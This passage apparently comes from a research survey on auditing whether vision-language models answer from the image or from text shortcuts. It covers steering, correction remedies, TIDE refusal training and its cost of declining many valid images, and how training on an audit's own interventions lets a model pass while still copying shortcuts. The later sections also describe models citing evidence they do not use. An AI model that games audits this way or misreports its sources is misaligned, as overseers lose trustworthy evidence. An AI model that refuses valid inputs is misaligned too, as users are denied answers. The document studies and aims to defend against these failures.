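This replaces the component of *h* along *u* with a fixed value *c*. One value of *c* makes the model favour the image and another makes it favour prior knowledge, so the prompt doesn't need to specify which to use. The table shows averages over the six models. An answer counts as correct if the model assigned it a higher probability than the alternative.

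| Condition | Followed the image when it should (%) | Followed prior knowledge when it should (%) | Did both on the same example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with instructions | 45.7 | 68.9 | 14.7 |
| Original model, with steering | 54.7 | 77.6 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned model, with instructions | 62.5 | 88.4 | 52.7 |

A model that ignored the instructions would score zero in the last column, because it would favour the same answer both times. Replacing *u* with a random direction lowered that score to 5.9%, so the improvement depended on the learned direction. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the activations changed which source determined the answer.

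The claim that models detect the evidence but merely fail to choose it has weaker support. Even with steering towards the image, models preferred the image's answer in only 54.7% of cases, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Some questions also require a further inference, such as working out which object is heavier from the tilt of a balance, and a model may preserve the picture of the balance but be unable to draw the conclusion. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced the least improvement on counting and weight.

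The comparison with text suggests the difficulty is partly specific to images. When a sentence stated the same fact as the picture, the original models followed it 73.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the picture. They ignored the two about equally well. But the sentence gives the answer outright, so the comparison includes the extra work of interpreting a picture.

The objection also applies in part to patching and steering. They identify what matters by changing part of the model and observing the output, and different processes within that part could still have the same effect. But they narrow the range of possible processes and can help an auditor decide whether a failure calls for better perception or better use of what the model already encodes. The existing evidence covers coarse features such as colour and number of legs. It may not extend to a faint shadow on an X-ray, because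 vision encoders often discard fine detail. These methods also require access to a model's activations, which outside auditors of commercial models usually lack.

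## Correcting answers and training models after a failed audit

An operator who learns that a model answered from the wrong evidence can have it answer again under tighter conditions. This corrects one response but does not change the model, so the same failure can recur. A developer can instead train the model to behave differently, which affects every later answer, including unaudited ones.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

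When a response fails the pass rule, Zhao and colleagues choose a remedy according to the diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | What this could mean for the grid model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported self-report | Require citations to admissible evidence and check the answer with engineering software | The model names the readings it used, and a power-flow program checks its answer |
| Explanation mismatch | Tie the explanation to recorded sources | The model can't credit the report for something it took from the map |
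| Shortcut or conflict use | Mask the fields that give the answer away, prompt with a counterfactual, or refer the case to a person | The event name disappears from the report before the model tries again |

The new answer needs its own removal tests because a remedy may change only the evidence the model cites, not the evidence it uses. A model told to cite the map and the measurements may do so and still copy the event name, which would raise its claimed alignment without improving its grounding.

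Zhao and colleagues therefore remove each input again and accept the new response only if it meets two conditions. The confidence interval for the change in grounding must lie entirely above zero, and the task score must not fall by more than a small tolerance. Both conditions compare the new response with the failed one, so a response could meet them if grounding rose reliably from 0.30 to 0.50 but the answer was wrong both times. An auditor should also apply the original pass rule to the new response.

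The researchers corrected the 89 shortcut and conflict cases that had failed. The average task score rose from 0.452 to 0.893, a gain of 0.442 with a 95% interval from 0.324 to 0.543. The grounding score rose from 0.816 to 0.979, a gain of 0.164 with an interval from 0.124 to 0.213. The task scores cover 75 of the 89 cases and the grounding scores cover 66, because the others lacked valid results from both before and after the correction.

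| Model | Failed cases | Gain in task score (valid pairs) | Gain in grounding (valid pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 16 | 0.62 (16) | 0.18 (16) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 28 | 0.62 (28) | 0.15 (28) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45 | 0.19 (31) | 0.17 (22) |

All the missing pairs come from Gemma, which also had by far the smallest gain in task score. Counting each missing pair as zero gain would lower the overall gains to about 0.37 for the task score and 0.12 for grounding.

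Masking can also raise grounding almost automatically. Once the event name is gone, removing the rest of the report may hardly affect the answer, so most of the measured reliance falls on the map and the measurements. Masking is a sensible way to protect one answer, but the model may still copy the next event name it sees. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often they used each remedy or how many responses met the two conditions. If a power-flow program supplied some of the answers, part of the gain in task score comes from the program.

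### What a second attempt might gain without correction

The 89 cases were in the experiment because they had failed. If bad luck contributed to the failures, a second attempt would do better on average without any correction, an effect known as regression to the mean. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It fails about 15 of them, and if it is asked those 15 again, it gets about 13 right. The score on those questions rises from 0 to about 0.85 with no change to the model or the prompt.

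The grid results suggest that simply asking again could account for much of the gain. Across all the stressed cases, the average task score was about 0.85 and the average grounding about 0.95. If the failures had been pure chance, asking again would have brought the failed cases to about those levels, only slightly below the reported 0.893 and 0.979. But a model that always chooses its most probable next word would give the same failed answer to the same prompt and gain nothing. The failed cases were also probably harder than average, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with plain regeneration, so we can't tell how much the correction added. The confidence intervals can't settle this because they measure only the precision of the estimated gain.

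A fair test would randomly split the failed cases into two halves. One half would get the correction, and the other would get a second attempt with a neutral instruction of similar length. Both would then go through the full set of removals. The neutral instruction is needed because new wording alone can change many answers, as Javadov and colleagues found with their self-report prompt. The researchers could also apply the correction to cases that had passed, to see how often it makes a good answer worse.

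### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues found that ordinary training only weakly penalizes a model for ignoring an image and lacks examples with missing or unrelated images. Their TIDE method addresses each gap in a separate stage.

The first stage contrasts the correct image for a question with incorrect ones. In the version they analyse mathematically, each image *v* receives a score called its evidence advantage:

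*A*(*v*) = log *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, blank)

Here *q* is the question and *a* the correct answer, so the score is high if the image makes the correct answer much more likely than a blank image does. With *K* candidate images, of which *v*₀ is the correct one, the loss is

*L* = −log [exp *A*(*v*₀) / (exp *A*(*v*₀) + … + exp *A*(*v*_{K−1}))]

A model that ignores images gives all *K* candidate images the same score, so its loss is log *K*, or 1.61 for five images. If the correct image scores 3 points higher than each of the other four, the loss falls to 0.18. Ahmed and colleagues prove that when images carry information about the answers, a model that ignores them cannot minimise the sum of this loss and the ordinary one.

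The theorem does not cover the contrast used in TIDE, which compares the internal representation of the question with those of five candidate images and does not use the answer. A model could do well on it by learning that a question about a colon goes with a medical scan, without learning to answer from the scan. In an earlier experiment, the researchers trained with the version that the theorem covers, and the mirage rate fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. One reason is that the blank-image term is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so this version does not train the model's response to a blank image.

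In the second stage, each of 3,000 training questions appears four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another X-ray) and an image of a different kind (such as a whiteboard). The model learns to give the correct answer in the first case and to decline in the other three. This stage appears to account for most of the reduction in the mirage rate. The first stage alone raised the rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. On a development set of 500 questions, the second stage alone brought the rate down to 6.1%, compared with 6.0% for both stages together.

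Ahmed and colleagues applied TIDE to ten base models and repeated the training with different random seeds for three of them, which gave 15 trained versions. They tested these on 1,000 new questions, each shown with three invalid images. The original models produced mirages in 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid cases, and the trained versions in 2.9% to 18.1%. GPT-5.5 judged the answers and probably overestimated these rates. On a development sample for one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 39.4% to 11.8% according to human labels, and from 44.8% to 13.9% according to GPT-5.5.

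Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the same kind as the correct one, such as a misfiled X-ray. Across the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B versions, the average rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on images of a different kind, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on images of the same kind. In the earlier experiment, a trained model still produced mirages for 56% and 59% of wrong images in two sets of chest X-rays, compared with 8% for scanned documents, though each figure is based on only 39 questions. Some of these cases are also hard for people to label. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to same-kind images and on 13 of 140 responses to blank ones.

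### The cost in refusals

Training a model to decline invalid images also makes it decline some valid ones. The table shows how much this can vary between versions of the same model.

| Model | Mirages on invalid images (%) | Valid images declined (%) | Accuracy on valid images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, original | 45.0 | 2.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 0 | 14.4 | 3.5 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 3 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 51.7 |
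| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 1 | 5.5 | 23.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, seed 2 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 45.7 |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 0 | 13.5 | 6.2 | 49.6 |
| InternVL3-8B, seed 1 | 2.9 | 44.3 | 35.9 |

The model with the lowest mirage rate in the study, 2.9%, also declines 44.3% of valid images. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B seem to differ mainly in how readily they decline. When the researchers made the first token of a refusal less likely, the seed 2 version declined 10.0% of valid images on the development set, down from 29.2%, but its mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. When they adjusted the seed 0 and seed 2 versions to decline equally often, the two mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 points. Developers can therefore trade fewer refusals for more mirages, or the reverse, after training.

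A separate program can also reject unsuitable images before the model answers. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. With this filter, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the same 6.0% mirage rate on the development set as the seed 2 version trained with TIDE. The filter rejected slightly fewer valid images than the TIDE version did, but accuracy on valid images was lower, at 38.4% compared with 45.4%. In 13 comparisons at equal refusal rates, the mirage rate was clearly lower with TIDE in nine and with the filter in one. The filter does not require access to the model's weights, so an operator could use it with a commercial model.

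The benefit carried over to MMStar, a benchmark not used for training. On 1,028 of its questions, the seed 0 version had a mirage rate of 5.2%, down from 38.0% for the original model. With the correct images, its accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 56.3% for the original, and it declined to answer 2.7% of the questions, up from 0.7%. On HallusionBench, which includes yes-or-no questions about illusions and edited figures, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after, a difference well within sampling error. So TIDE taught the model when to withhold an answer, but there is no sign that it made the model better at reading images.

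### Rewarding correct answers to questions that need the image

Training can also target accuracy on questions that text alone cannot answer. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. It wrote one by making the original question harder, two by combining smaller questions about the image, and one from the image alone. Because the images stay the same, differences in accuracy must come from the questions.

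All eleven models did worse on the new questions than on the originals, and worst on those written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, fell from 69.3% to 42.0%. Lost text clues cannot explain most of this fall, although Singla and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of reliance on text. Without images, the six open-weight models they tested answered only 1.5% to 9.4% of questions correctly, original and new questions alike. The new questions were also harder, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the reference answers written from the image alone. The results for commercial models are less reliable, because the scores by category imply about 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the questions written from the image alone, while the overall table gives 31.6%.

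The questions are useful for training because models score low on them without the images, so a model can seldom earn a reward by guessing from the text. Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward was 0.7 for a correct answer plus 0.3 for using the required format. They trained a separate version for each question type on 440 images and tested it on the other 100.

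| How Gemini wrote the question | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made the original question harder | 22.2 | 39.3 |
| Combined smaller questions written all at once | 26.1 | 49.4 |
| Combined the original with smaller questions from a chat | 34.0 | 60.7 |
| Used the image alone | 21.5 | 39.3 |

On 200 questions from other sources, accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. The researchers acknowledge that better formatting may partly explain the gains on their own test. They treat the gains on other sources as free of this problem, but a model that has learned to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer could score higher on any benchmark.

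They conclude that training reduced reliance on text, but they do not report testing the trained models without images. Suppose accuracy rises from 22% to 39% with images and stays at 5% without them. The images' contribution then doubles from 17 to 34 points. If accuracy without images instead rises from 5% to 22%, the images still contribute 17 points, and the model has improved in some other way. The published results are consistent with both cases. The vision encoder stayed frozen during training, so any improvement in how the model uses images must have come from its language layers.

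### Training on the audit's own interventions

An audit is less informative if the model has trained on the same alterations. Ahmed and colleagues provide direct evidence of this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different combinations of valid and invalid images, using only the second stage of TIDE.

| Training images | Mirages, black image (%) | Mirages, same kind (%) | Mirages, different kind (%) | Valid images declined (%) |
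|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Valid and black | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and same kind | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Valid and different kind | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

After training on valid and black images, the model declined every black image and accepted every valid one. An auditor who tested only these two kinds of image would give it a perfect score, but it produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong images, far more than before training. Likewise, the MMA-Bench model that learned to decline black frames never declined when the sound was missing.

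The problem is worse when the auditor wants to know what a model does with complete inputs. Suppose a grid model copies the event name whenever the report contains one, and uses the map and the measurements only if the name is missing. Removing any single input leaves its answer unchanged, so the audit is inconclusive. A developer then trains it to decline whenever the map or the measurements are marked as missing. Removing either now changes the answer, but removing the report still does not, so the behavioural weights are 0.5 for the map, 0.5 for the measurements and 0 for the report. These weights match the requirement, so the model passes with a grounding of 1, even though it still copies the event name whenever all the inputs are present.

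The training may still be worthwhile, because a model should decline when essential evidence is missing. But the model's response to a missing map no longer indicates how it uses a map it is given. The auditor needs interventions the developer did not use in training, and these should differ from the trained ones in more than appearance.

A retrained model needs to be tested on new types of invalid image as well as new questions. When Ahmed and colleagues left out one subject at a time during training, the average mirage rate on the omitted subjects was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% with training on all ten. This shows that the model can decline to answer in an unfamiliar subject, but the invalid images were of the same three types as in training. The MMStar result has the same limitation.

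A test on a type of image left out of training can still be too easy. In the earlier experiment, the researchers trained a model to reject wrong images of the same kind as the correct one, which are harder to recognise as wrong than images of a different kind. Its mirage rate on different-kind images fell from 24.4% to 5.4%, even though its training included none of them. Training on different-kind images instead left the mirage rate on same-kind images higher than the original model's.

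Damaged images are a more independent test because TIDE does not include them in training. The seed 2 version declined 29.2% of questions about valid images and 63.0% when those images were heavily blurred, so it responds to lost detail as well as to black frames. But it answered only 17.2% of the questions about blurred images correctly, compared with 23.4% for the original model, so it may have declined some questions that it could still have answered.

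The most useful held-out interventions are those where the model should give a different answer, since a model that habitually declines will fail them. In the grid example, the auditor could change the event name in the report so that it contradicts the other evidence, and a model that copies the name would give the wrong event. For X-rays, the auditor could swap in another patient's image that shows the opposite finding. It also helps to include cases where the model should keep its answer despite a familiar warning sign. For example, the auditor could move the measurements into the report and mark the original table as missing. All the evidence is still available, so a model that declines has reacted to the marker.

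The auditor would have to keep these cases from the developer and replace them once they became part of training. Singla and colleagues trained their models without altered images, so removing or swapping images would still be an informative test of whether those models came to rely more on the images.
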